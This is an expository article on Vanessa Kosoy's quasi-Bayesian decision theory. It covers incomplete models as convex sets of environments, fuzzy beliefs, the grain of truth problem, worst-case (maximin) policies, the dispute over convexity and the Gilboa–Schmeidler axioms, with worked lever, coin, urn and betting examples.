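# Quasi-Bayesian decision theory: sets of incomplete models, equilibrium priors and maximin policies

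## Single priors, and what happens when the truth lies outside them

Quasi-Bayesian decision theory is a theory of choice for an agent that only partly understands its surroundings. A Bayesian agent, the standard model of rational choice, assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world and takes the course of action with the highest average payoff. A quasi-Bayesian agent, as the researcher Vanessa Kosoy defined the term, also uses partial descriptions, each compatible with many worlds, and judges a course of action by its lowest expected payoff across those worlds. The theory takes its sets of probability distributions from statistics and its worst-case reasoning from the theory of two-player games. It is meant to address a weakness in the Bayesian model, whose main guarantees hold only if one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

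### Environments, policies and priors

An environment is a complete rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy is the agent's side of the exchange: it gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after any history. Run a policy $\pi$ against an environment $\mu$ and the pair produces a probability distribution over complete histories. A utility function attaches a number to each history, and $V(\pi,\mu)$ denotes the average of that number, the expected utility of $\pi$ in $\mu$. A prior $\zeta$ assigns a probability to each environment the agent considers, so that the policy's expected utility under the prior is

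$$V(\pi,\zeta)=\sum_\mu \zeta(\mu)\,V(\pi,\mu).$$

A policy is Bayes-optimal for $\zeta$ if no other policy makes this sum larger.

Suppose an agent twice chooses which of two levers to pull. The right lever always pays 0.6. The left lever always pays 1 in the "generous" environment and nothing in the "empty" one. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the generous environment.

| Policy | Generous | Empty | Expected utility | At $p=0.5$ |
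|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | $1.2$ | 1.2 |
| Left twice | 2 | 0 | $2p$ | 1.0 |
| Right, then left | 1.6 | 0.6 | $0.6+p$ | 1.1 |
| Test: left, then left again only if it paid | 2 | 0.6 | $0.6+1.4p$ | 1.3 |

At even odds the Bayes-optimal policy is the test, because the agent can use what it learns from the first pull. For a single pull, the right lever would be better (0.6 against 0.5). The test stays optimal as long as $p$ exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43). Below that, the agent pulls right twice and never finds out about the left lever, so if the environment is generous it collects 1.2 instead of 2. A Bayesian agent can therefore act badly even when the truth is among its hypotheses, although its predictions are more reliable.

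### Realizability and the grain of truth

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If the prior gives the true environment a weight $w>0$, then the agent's forecast, which averages the hypotheses, assigns every sequence of observations at least $w$ times its true probability. Suppose a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The agent's total loss then exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the truth by at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long the sequence runs. For $w=1/1000$ this bound is about 6.9. Because the bound is fixed, the average excess loss per observation shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

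The assumption is hard to defend once the world contains the agent. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Alex Appel (as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, argues that if the environment takes more computing power than the learning algorithm has, the algorithm can't run any hypothesis that describes the environment perfectly. Kosoy gave two arguments about self-knowledge in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. First, an agent that hears a forecast of its own action may do the opposite, making the forecast false. Second, an agent has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so it is more complex than any of them, or, as she put it, "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". More hardware doesn't help, because the agent grows along with its hypotheses.

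The same difficulty arises when the environment contains other agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if two players each predict the other by running the other's computation, they enter an infinite loop. Even the prior of the theoretical agent AIXI, which covers every computable environment, excludes a world containing a second AIXI, because AIXI itself is uncomputable.

When realizability holds among players, game theorists say the players have a grain of truth, a term that follows work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines this exactly for a class of policies and a class of games, using two conditions. First, whatever policies from the class the other players use, a player's beliefs must give positive probability to anything that can happen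 with positive probability. Second, some policy that is Bayes-optimal for those beliefs must belong to the class. The two conditions are hard to meet together because enlarging the class makes the opponents harder to predict, and the best response to them may then need more computing power than any policy in the class has. Both conditions are trivially met if each player's class holds only that player's policy from a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone), but then nobody has anything to learn. For richer classes, the decades after 1993 brought mostly impossibility results.

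The solution used a device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It randomizes its answer wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used it to build the first rich class, and Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains the result that a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth even among Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, report that the earlier work had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they supply one.

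So the grain of truth problem has a general solution, but it is for idealized players. They all rely on one commonly known oracle that is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers but can never determine how close they are. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Self-AIXI, an agent of this family, has a model of its own policy but still does not treat itself as part of the environment. A reflective oracle also does not help an ordinary agent deal with a weather system that is too complicated for the agent to simulate.

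### A coin outside the hypotheses

Suppose a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses about a coin, that heads has probability 0.2 and that heads has probability 0.7, and starts at even odds. The coin is fair, so realizability fails. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by $0.7/0.2=3.5$ and each tail multiplies them by $0.3/0.8=0.375$, so a head and a tail together multiply them by about 1.31. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.7 are roughly 800,000 to one.

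Now someone offers the agent, before every toss, a ticket that costs 0.60 and pays 1 on heads. The agent values the ticket at 0.70, so it buys every time and loses 0.10 per toss on average. The losses don't correct its belief in 0.7, because each further pair of one head and one tail strengthens that belief. Its excess score under the logarithmic rule grows by about 0.087 per toss, or 87 over a thousand tosses. If it had given the fair coin a prior weight of one in a thousand, its excess score could never have exceeded 6.9.

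The posterior concentrates on 0.7 because that hypothesis is closer to the truth than 0.2 in relative entropy, the average excess in logarithmic score (0.087 against 0.223). Being closer in this sense does not necessarily lead to good decisions. An agent convinced of the "worse" hypothesis, 0.2, would refuse the tickets and lose nothing.

If the hypotheses are equally far from the truth, say 0.25 and 0.75, the posterior never settles. The odds on 0.75 are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, and that difference keeps fluctuating. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96 per cent chance that the agent is more than 700-to-one sure of one of the hypotheses, but which one it favours will keep changing forever.

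A prior that includes every bias between 0 and 1 works for this coin. It fails for a sequence in which every second toss is heads and a process the agent cannot model determines the rest. If half of the rest are heads, the agent settles on a bias of 0.75 and forecasts 0.75 every time, although half of the tosses are certain to be heads. The agent could add a hypothesis that the even tosses are heads, but a complete hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd ones. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked why one should not average over all the possibilities for the unknown part. Kosoy answered that any average the agent can compute is itself a single, definite forecast that is computable, so the agent remains certain that the world is no more complex than its hypotheses. She allowed that some guarantees survive a wrong prior if the environment is ergodic (roughly, if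 it settles into a stable statistical pattern), but she considers that assumption unrealistic.

### Knightian uncertainty and games against an opponent

The alternative is to leave the odd tosses without probabilities. Uncertainty that an agent does not express as probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. An agent with Knightian uncertainty sees clearly that it has no grounds for ruling out all probability values but one. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes such an agent from one that is committed to a single probability but cannot say exactly which.

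Suppose the agent in the lever problem assigns the generous environment the whole interval of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. The test is worth 1.02 at 0.3 and 1.23 at 0.45, while pulling right twice is worth 1.2. The agent can't choose between them by expected utility alone, so it needs a further rule. Kosoy uses one from game theory.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Imagine a farmer who plants rice or millet and an opponent who picks the weather so as to spoil the harvest. Kosoy and Appel call such an imaginary opponent Murphy, after Murphy's law. The farmer's yields are:

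| | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4 | 0 |
| Millet | 1 | 3 |

If the farmer has to name a crop outright, millet is the safer, with at least 1 guaranteed. This is the maximin value, the largest minimum. If Murphy has to name the season outright, a dry one holds the farmer to 3, which is the minimax value, the smallest maximum. Writing $u(x,y)$ for the farmer's payoff when the farmer plays $x$ and Murphy plays $y$, one always has

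$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)\;\le\;\min_y\max_x u(x,y),$$

and here the gap runs from 1 to 3.

Mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, close it. A farmer who plants rice with probability 1/3 expects $\tfrac13\cdot4+\tfrac23\cdot1=2$ in a wet season and $\tfrac23\cdot3=2$ in a dry one. If Murphy makes the two seasons equally likely, rice and millet each yield 2 on average, so the farmer cannot get more than that. The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game a Nash equilibrium is the same thing as a saddle point, a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ with

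$$u(x,y^*)\le u(x^*,y^*)\le u(x^*,y)\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

The left inequality means that the farmer cannot gain by changing strategy, and the right one means that Murphy cannot lower the payoff. Together they imply that the maximin and minimax values are equal. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has such a point in mixed strategies.

In terms of decisions, the farmer's crops are policies and the seasons are environments. Murphy's mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over environments, or prior. The farmer's mixed strategy also assumes that Murphy knows the probabilities but cannot see which crop is drawn. Diffractor and Vanessa keep to deterministic policies partly because an agent that is part of the world may have no source of random bits that its surroundings cannot read.

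### Three meanings of "quasi-Bayesian"

Girón and Ríos (1980), in *Quasi-Bayesian behaviour*, used "quasi-Bayesian" for agents that give up one axiom of Bayesian theory, that every two acts are comparable. They found that the resulting theory is still coherent and includes the Bayesian theory as a special case. Such an incomplete ranking arises when an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every prior in a set. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, the lever-puller ranks both "right twice" and the test above "left twice", but does not rank those two against each other.

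Levi uses the name for a condition on choice. His quasi-Bayesian may hold many probability distributions but may choose only E-admissible options, which are the available options that maximize expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Pulling right twice and the test are both E-admissible, but "left twice" is not, because it isn't optimal anywhere in the interval. Levi opposes maximin as a general rule because it can select an option that is not best under any distribution in the set, and he counts those who insist on it among the "anti Bayesians".

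From 2019, Kosoy used "quasi-Bayesian" for agents that use incomplete models, which are sets of environments with some property in common, and choose a policy that maximizes worst-case expected utility over the set. Under this rule, the lever-puller pulls right twice, which guarantees 1.2, while the test yields 1.02 at the pessimistic end of the interval. From here on, "quasi-Bayesian" refers to Kosoy's theory unless another name is attached.

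She started from the grain of truth problem, and at first proposed that an agent minimize its largest possible regret, the shortfall from the best expected utility attainable in the true environment. She chose this over maximin because maximin can fail to distinguish between policies. If nothing is certain about a set of slot machines, for example, no policy guarantees more than the lowest payoff, so all policies tie. In a follow-up on agents she called "semi-Bayesian", she nevertheless went back to worst-case expected utility, mainly because the mathematics was simpler. She then wrote a paper on pure forecasting. Its abstract places incomplete models between the realizable and unrealizable settings, and appears in *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she was a research associate. The 2019 work under the name "quasi-Bayesian" added fuzzy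 beliefs, which admit environments to a degree, and problems in which someone predicts the agent's behavior.

Appel meant to write these scattered ideas up in one short post. The details did not work, mainly because he and Kosoy could not find a good way to update a set of environments on new evidence. Their attempt to fix them grew into a larger theory, which they published in 2020 as infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy told AXRP that it builds on what statisticians call imprecise probability, a field she had read little about when she had the idea. The 2020 posts now begin with a note recommending that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, which develops most of the theory for closed convex sets of probability distributions.

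## Incomplete models: beliefs as sets of environments

If an agent in the lever problem knows only that the right lever always pays 0.6, its incomplete model is the set of all environments where that is true. This set includes environments where the left lever's payoff depends on the whole record of earlier pulls. Kosoy suggested on AXRP thinking of such a set as a property the world might have.

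For an agent that only watches and forecasts, an environment is a probability distribution over sequences of observations. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model in this setting as a convex set of such distributions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. Kosoy calls it a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty, because each member assigns probabilities to observations but the model assigns no probabilities to its members. Although at most one complete hypothesis can be the true distribution, several incomplete models can hold of the same environment at once, just as a number can be both even and larger than ten.

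### A law for every other bit

An agent faces an infinite sequence of bits, numbered from 1. It knows that each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.9, whatever came before, and knows nothing about the even-numbered bits. Its incomplete model contains every distribution in which the odd-numbered bits follow this rule. In some of these distributions the even-numbered bits are all zero, in others each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and in others no program could compute the even-numbered bits.

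The obvious prior for a Bayesian treats the even bits as fair coin flips. This prior is one member of the set, and a far stronger belief than "no idea". It assigns a probability of less than one in a billion to the first thousand even bits containing fewer than 400 ones. And because it treats the bits as independent, its forecast for the next even bit is still 0.5 after a hundred zeros in a row.

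Suppose that before every odd bit the agent can pay 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1. The fair-coin Bayesian and the quasi-Bayesian both value the ticket at 0.90 and buy it. Before every even bit, the agent can buy a similar ticket for 0.40. The Bayesian expects to gain 0.10 on each and buys them all. If the even bits are all zero, it loses 40 over a hundred tickets. The quasi-Bayesian declines these tickets because it would lose 0.40 on each in the worst environment in its set. But if the even bits are all ones, it passes up a gain of 60 over the same hundred tickets.

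A more flexible prior would adjust to a run of zeros, but even a very broad prior can fail to learn a law that fixes only some of the bits. The standard example of such a prior is the Solomonoff predictor, which, roughly, mixes all computable forecasting rules and gives more weight to those with short programs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) recounts a construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, yet the predictor fails to learn this. They use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, infinitely often, its probability for the correct even bit falls short of 1 by a fixed margin. A normalized version of the predictor does learn such rules, and Kusum proves that a version built on a reflective oracle also learns rules that only confine the next bit's probability to an interval. So a single prior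 can sometimes learn a partial law, but a Bayesian agent will still bet according to the prior's probabilities on all the bits the law doesn't cover.

Partial knowledge can be about a whole process, not just particular moments. Kosoy describes a sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2 and, with probability 0.3, replaces the true reading with a uniformly random one. Each value then has probability at least 0.1 at every reading, whatever process lies behind the sensor. The set of all distributions that satisfy this bound is an incomplete model of the process. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies the idea to planning. An agent can group a system's many states into a few, leave the detailed dynamics unspecified, and still have performance guarantees for the full system.

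### Averages of environments

Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be environments and let $\lambda$ be a weight between 0 and 1. The mixture $\kappa=\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\nu$ works like this: before anything happens, a lottery selects $\mu$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\nu$ otherwise, and the selected environment then runs forever. To see that $\kappa$ is itself an environment, write $\mu(h)$ for the product of the probabilities that $\mu$ gives to the observations in a history $h$, given the actions in $h$. Then $\kappa(h)=\lambda\mu(h)+(1-\lambda)\nu(h)$, and the probability of the next observation $o$ is

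$$\kappa(o\mid h)=\frac{\lambda\,\mu(h)\,\mu(o\mid h)+(1-\lambda)\,\nu(h)\,\nu(o\mid h)}{\lambda\,\mu(h)+(1-\lambda)\,\nu(h)}.$$

This fully specifies the distribution of the next observation after any history that can occur, so it meets the definition of an environment. The weights on $\mu$ and $\nu$ change according to Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in.

Because the lottery happens only once, an equal mixture of a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin gives heads on the first toss with probability 1/2, and every later toss repeats the first. Averaging the two coins afresh at each toss would give a fair coin, which is a different environment.

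When a policy $\pi$ meets the mixture, the probability of each complete history is the weighted average of its probabilities under $\mu$ and $\nu$. Expected utility is a sum over histories, so

$$V(\pi,\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\nu)=\lambda V(\pi,\mu)+(1-\lambda)V(\pi,\nu).$$

Because expected utility is linear in the environment, an agent with a prior over several environments ranks policies the same way as an agent that is certain of their prior-weighted average. Each point of a convex set can therefore be read as a prior. The lever-puller from the previous section, who put the probability of the generous environment between 0.3 and 0.45, has a convex incomplete model. Each value of $p$ in that interval is one environment, so the test's value, $0.6+1.4p$, is linear in $p$.

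The model for the bit sequence is convex too. Kusum treats a whole family of such models at once. Write $\mu(\sigma)$ for the probability that the sequence begins with the string $\sigma$, and $\mu(\sigma1)$ for the probability that it begins with $\sigma$ followed by a 1. A model that confines the next bit's probability of being 1 to an interval from $l(\sigma)$ to $u(\sigma)$ consists of the distributions with

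$$l(\sigma)\,\mu(\sigma)\le\mu(\sigma1)\le u(\sigma)\,\mu(\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\sigma.$$

If two distributions satisfy these inequalities, so does any weighted average of them, because both sides are linear in $\mu$. In the bit example, $l=u=0.9$ before an odd bit, and $l=0$ and $u=1$ before an even bit.

### Mixing two models, or taking their union

An agent with two incomplete models $A$ and $B$ can combine them in two ways. If it has a probability $w$ for $A$, it can form the weighted mixture

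$$wA+(1-w)B=\{\,w\mu+(1-w)\nu:\mu\in A,\ \nu\in B\,\}.$$

That is, the mixture contains every average of one member of $A$ and one member of $B$, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. Murphy picks the two members separately, so the worst case of a policy over the mixture is $w$ times its worst case over $A$ plus $1-w$ times its worst case over $B$. Kosoy pointed out in the AXRP interview that a Bayesian does the same with a prior over ordinary hypotheses. Agents that learn use priors over incomplete models in this way.

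If the agent has no probability for $A$, it can take the union of the sets instead. The worst case over the union is the lower of the two worst cases.

Suppose one box holds coins whose probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.4 (model $A$), and another holds coins whose probability of heads is between 0.7 and 0.9 (model $B$). Someone takes a coin from one of the boxes. If they chose the box by a fair lottery, the appropriate model is the half-and-half mixture of $A$ and $B$, which puts the probability of heads between 0.45 and 0.65. If the agent knows nothing about how they chose, the appropriate model is the union of $A$ and $B$, in which the lowest probability of heads is 0.2 and the highest is 0.9. The table gives the worst-case expected gain on a ticket that pays 1 on heads, a ticket that pays 1 on tails, and both tickets together.

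| Purchase | $A$ | $B$ | Mixture, $w=0.5$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket for 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Tails ticket for 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Both for 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

With the mixture, the agent would buy either ticket by itself, but with the union it would buy neither by itself. It would buy the pair in both cases, because one of the tickets is sure to pay. Under a single prior, the value of the pair would equal the sum of the two separate values. Worst-case values don't add up this way, because Murphy minimizes the value of one ticket with a low probability of heads and the value of the other with a high probability.

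The union has a gap between 0.4 and 0.7, so it isn't convex. Filling the gap with mixtures gives its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Kosoy told AXRP that the convex hull of two models can be read as "or" and their intersection as "and". For instance, only one distribution belongs to both the model in which odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9 and the model in which every even bit repeats its predecessor, so the two partial descriptions together make a complete one. She also noted that "or" does not behave quite as it does in ordinary logic. For a single coin toss, the hull of "two-headed" and "two-tailed" contains every probability of heads from 0 to 1, so "fair, and either two-headed or two-tailed" is consistent, although "fair and two-headed" and "fair and two-tailed" are both contradictions.

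### Fuzzy beliefs

An environment either belongs to an incomplete model or doesn't. Kosoy's fuzzy beliefs relax this. Each is a function $\varphi$ that gives every environment a degree of membership between 0 and 1, with two conditions: the supremum of the degrees is 1, and the function is concave, so that a mixture's degree is at least the weighted average of its components' degrees. With utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value of a policy under a fuzzy belief is

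$$V(\pi,\varphi)=1+\inf_\mu\big(V(\pi,\mu)-\varphi(\mu)\big).$$

If we move the 1 inside the brackets, Murphy minimizes $V(\pi,\mu)+(1-\varphi(\mu))$. Murphy can now choose any environment, but choosing one with degree 0.8 adds 0.2 to the agent's value as a penalty for Murphy.

An incomplete model should come out as a special case. Let $\Phi$ be a closed convex set of environments and let $m$ be the lowest expected utility of $\pi$ over $\Phi$. The function that equals 1 on $\Phi$ and 0 elsewhere won't do as a fuzzy belief, because it drops to 0 immediately outside the set and so isn't concave. Let $\varphi$ be the smallest concave function that equals 1 on $\Phi$. Its value at $\mu$ is the largest weight $\lambda$ for which one can write $\mu=\lambda\alpha+(1-\lambda)\beta$ with $\alpha$ in $\Phi$ and $\beta$ any environment whatever. The value formula then gives exactly $m$:

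1. If $\mu$ is in $\Phi$, then $\varphi(\mu)=1$, and $1+V(\pi,\mu)-\varphi(\mu)=V(\pi,\mu)$. The lowest of these numbers is $m$, so $V(\pi,\varphi)\le m$.
2. If $\mu$ is outside $\Phi$ and has degree $\lambda$, linearity gives $V(\pi,\mu)=\lambda V(\pi,\alpha)+(1-\lambda)V(\pi,\beta)$. Here $V(\pi,\alpha)\ge m$ because $\alpha$ is in $\Phi$, and $V(\pi,\beta)\ge0$ because utility is never negative. So $V(\pi,\mu)\ge\lambda m$.
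3. Hence $1+V(\pi,\mu)-\lambda\ge 1-\lambda+\lambda m=m+(1-\lambda)(1-m)\ge m$, where the last step uses $m\le1$. Murphy gains nothing by leaving $\Phi$, and $V(\pi,\varphi)=m$.

If utilities could exceed 1, the penalty in this argument might be too small to keep Murphy inside the set.

To illustrate fuzzy beliefs, consider one toss of a coin with probability $q$ of heads, where the agent gets utility 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Certainty that the coin is fair corresponds to $\varphi(q)=1-2|q-0.5|$, and the value is 0.5. Complete ignorance corresponds to $\varphi(q)=1$ everywhere, and the value is 0. An intermediate example is $\varphi(q)=1-0.4|q-0.5|$. Murphy's best choice is then $q=0$, where the expected utility is 0 and the penalty is 0.2, so the value is 0.2. This agent leans towards a fair coin without fully excluding any other value of $q$. The later theory builds the penalty into the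 set itself by attaching an offset to each member, which also helps with updating.

AlexMennen, writing on the Alignment Forum, orders fuzzy beliefs by how specific they are. One belief is more specific than another if its degrees are lower or equal everywhere, so ordinary probability distributions are the most specific beliefs. Some beliefs that differ in this order still lead to the same choices. For example, the belief $1-1.5|q-0.5|$ is less specific than certainty that the coin is fair, but both lead to the same choices among bets on a single toss. With utilities between 0 and 1, moving $q$ away from 0.5 by some amount lowers the expected utility by at most that amount, while the penalty rises by 1.5 times that amount.

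### The dispute over convexity

Kosoy's definition requires convexity, as did Levi's much earlier theory. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object that this rules out some natural beliefs. One of their examples is a die whose maker favoured either the 1 or the 2 at the other's expense, so that the favoured face has probability 3/12 and the other 1/12. This belief is a set of two probability distributions, but a convex set that contains both must also contain every mixture of them.

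They consider independence the most serious case. Suppose an agent knows that two tosses of a coin are independent and have the same probability $p$ of heads, somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability of two heads is 0.01 if $p = 0.1$ and 0.25 if $p = 0.5$. An even mixture of these two distributions gives two heads probability 0.13. Under that mixture each toss has probability 0.3 of heads, so independence would require 0.09. The mixture violates the independence that the agent was sure of, yet any convex set containing the two distributions must include it.

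Kyburg and Pittarelli then show how an opponent can exploit an agent that posts odds according to this mixture. The agent pays \$13 for a ticket that returns \$100 on two heads. It also accepts \$25.50 for a ticket on which it must pay \$150 if the tosses come up heads and then tails. Both prices are fair by its odds. Its true expected result from the pair, in dollars, is

$$250p^2-150p+12.5,$$

which is zero at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.5$ and negative everywhere in between, with a loss of \$10 at $p=0.3$.

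A quasi-Bayesian agent does not fall into this trap, because it never adopts a single member of the hull as its odds. Buying the ticket on two heads has a worst case of −\$12, at $p=0.1$. Selling the other ticket also has a worst case of −\$12, at $p=0.5$, and the pair has a worst case of −\$10. The agent refuses all three deals. It would refuse them whether its set contained only the independent coins or their whole convex hull, because for any mixture of environments $\mu_i$ with weights $\lambda_i$,

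$$V\Big(\pi,\sum_i\lambda_i\mu_i\Big)=\sum_i\lambda_iV(\pi,\mu_i)\ge\min_iV(\pi,\mu_i).$$

Adding mixtures to a set doesn't change the worst case of any policy, because an average can't be lower than the lowest of the numbers that go into it. (This holds even though the expected result above is quadratic in $p$, because it is linear in the probabilities of the four possible outcomes, which define the environment.) Kosoy makes a related remark about her forecasting theorem, that one might as well assume the set is convex, since its convex hull meets the same conditions.

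The objection therefore does not affect maximin choice between policies, but it does affect Levi's rule. Suppose a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, and an agent may take a ticket paying 1 on heads, a ticket paying 1 on tails, or 0.60 in cash. Maximin selects the cash whether the set is just the two coins or their convex hull. Under Levi's rule, cash is not E-admissible with just the two coins, because under each coin one of the tickets is worth 1. It is E-admissible with the hull, because at even odds each ticket is worth only 0.50. Kyburg and Pittarelli give a similar example and call the result unnecessary indecisiveness.

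The reply also depends on forming the hull from whole environments. Suppose an agent watches the first toss of the same coin, then pays 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the second toss matches. It gains 0.40 with either coin, and with any mixture of them, because a mixture is only a lottery between the coins at the start. Allowing every probability from 0 to 1 on each toss separately would admit the sequence heads, tails, and the worst case would fall to −0.60. Kyburg and Pittarelli object that intermediate odds on the die may be reasonable for a single bet but are sure to lose in the long run. This is a good argument against allowing intermediate probabilities on each roll separately, but the hull of whole environments contains no die with an intermediate bias that persists from roll to roll.

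A set of environments and its convex hull can express different beliefs. *Why Do We Need Foundations for Modelling Uncertainties?* (2013) mentions the everyday case of someone who is unsure of a coin's bias but quite certain that its tosses are independent. The set of independent coins expresses that certainty, but its hull does not if independence has to hold in every member. The hull does preserve independence in a weaker sense, because the probability of heads on the second toss ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 over the hull both before and after the agent sees the first toss. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) notes that the two main approaches to defining independence agree for a single distribution but not in general for convex sets.

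Diffractor and Vanessa would treat a set and its hull as the same belief. They require distinct hypotheses to behave differently in some relevant respect, and by that standard even some environments outside the hull are redundant. Suppose an agent chooses action 0 or 1 and then sees outcome 0 or 1, and its set contains one environment where the outcome is always 0 and another where it is always 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome copies the action, changes no worst case for a deterministic policy, since such a policy leads to the same result in the third environment as in one of the other two. Their standard is sensible if the set is used only to guide choices. But an agent that also has to report what it knows, or pass its knowledge on to someone with a different decision rule, has reason to keep the original set.

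Updating can also make the difference between the set and its convex hull affect choice. If the agent only conditions every member on the evidence, using the hull still doesn't change its choices, because a conditioned mixture is a mixture of conditioned members with new weights. If the agent also discards members that fit the evidence badly, using the hull can change them. Suppose the set contains just two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.1 and 0.5, and the agent drops any member that gave the data less than half the probability the best-fitting member did. After two heads it drops the 0.1 coin, and its lowest probability for a third head is 0.5. Had it started from the hull, it would have kept some mixtures that include the 0.1 coin, and the lowest probability would be about 0.483.

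## The maximin rule and its rivals

An incomplete model gives each policy a range of expected utilities, and Kosoy's rule compares only the lowest points of these ranges. For a closed set of environments $\Phi$, a maximin policy is one that attains

$$\max_\pi\min_{\mu\in\Phi}V(\pi,\mu).$$

Statisticians call the rule Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of priors.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet names one or more colours and pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn has one of them. Let $\beta$ be the probability of black, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Yellow then has probability $2/3-\beta$.

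| Bet | Expected utility | Worst case | Murphy's choice of $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $1/3$ | 1/3 | any |
| Black | $\beta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $1-\beta$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | $2/3$ | 2/3 | any |

A maximin agent prefers red to black (1/3 against 0) and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow (2/3 against 1/3). People usually make the same choices, but no single prior yields both preferences. The first preference requires $\beta<1/3$, while the second requires $2/3>1-\beta$, that is, $\beta>1/3$. An agent with $\beta=1/3$ is indifferent within each pair, so it could make the usual choices but wouldn't prefer them. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people deliberately and consistently choose in ways that fit no probabilities.

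The urn is weaker evidence for maximin than it may seem, because a milder rule can produce the same choices. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) credits Ellsberg with suggesting this rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst case and the expected utility under one particular prior in the set. Suppose the worst case has weight $\varepsilon$ and the particular prior is $\beta=1/3$. Black is then worth $(1-\varepsilon)/3$ against 1/3 for red, and red-or-yellow is worth $(2-\varepsilon)/3$ against 2/3 for black-or-yellow, so any positive $\varepsilon$ produces the usual choices. Telling the rules apart would require looking at prices. A maximin agent pays nothing for the bet on black, but an agent with $\varepsilon=0.25$ pays up to 0.25.

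### The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; final version 1989) identifies which preferences amount to maximizing a worst case. In its setting, an act assigns a lottery over prizes to each possible state of the world. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state, as if a coin toss decided which act's lottery to run.

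Four of their six axioms are standard:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture of them is worse.
- If $f$ gives at least as good a lottery as $g$ in every state, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

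The remaining two concern hedging. Under expected utility theory's independence axiom, an agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ also prefers a mixture of $f$ with any third act $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$, and likewise for indifference. A maximin agent violates this at the urn. It is indifferent between black and yellow, since each has a worst case of 0. Mixing yellow half and half with yellow leaves it unchanged, still worth 0. But mixing black half and half with yellow hedges the bet, which then wins with probability $\tfrac12\beta+\tfrac12(\tfrac23-\beta)=\tfrac13$ whatever the urn contains, so the agent prefers this mixture to yellow when the axiom requires indifference.

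Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep only certainty-independence, which requires the preference to survive mixing with a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state. A constant act can't serve as a hedge. If its utility is $c$ and $V(f,\mu)$ is the expected utility of $f$ under the prior $\mu$, then

$$\min_\mu\big[\alpha V(f,\mu)+(1-\alpha)c\big]=\alpha\min_\mu V(f,\mu)+(1-\alpha)c,$$

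so mixing with it rescales and shifts every act's worst case in the same way. The last axiom, uncertainty aversion, gives hedging its direction: if the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, then a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

By the theorem, an agent satisfies the axioms, leaving aside the one that excludes total indifference, if and only if it ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some non-empty, closed and convex set $C$ of priors, for some utility function. The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. If the agent also satisfies the axiom excluding total indifference, $C$ is unique too.

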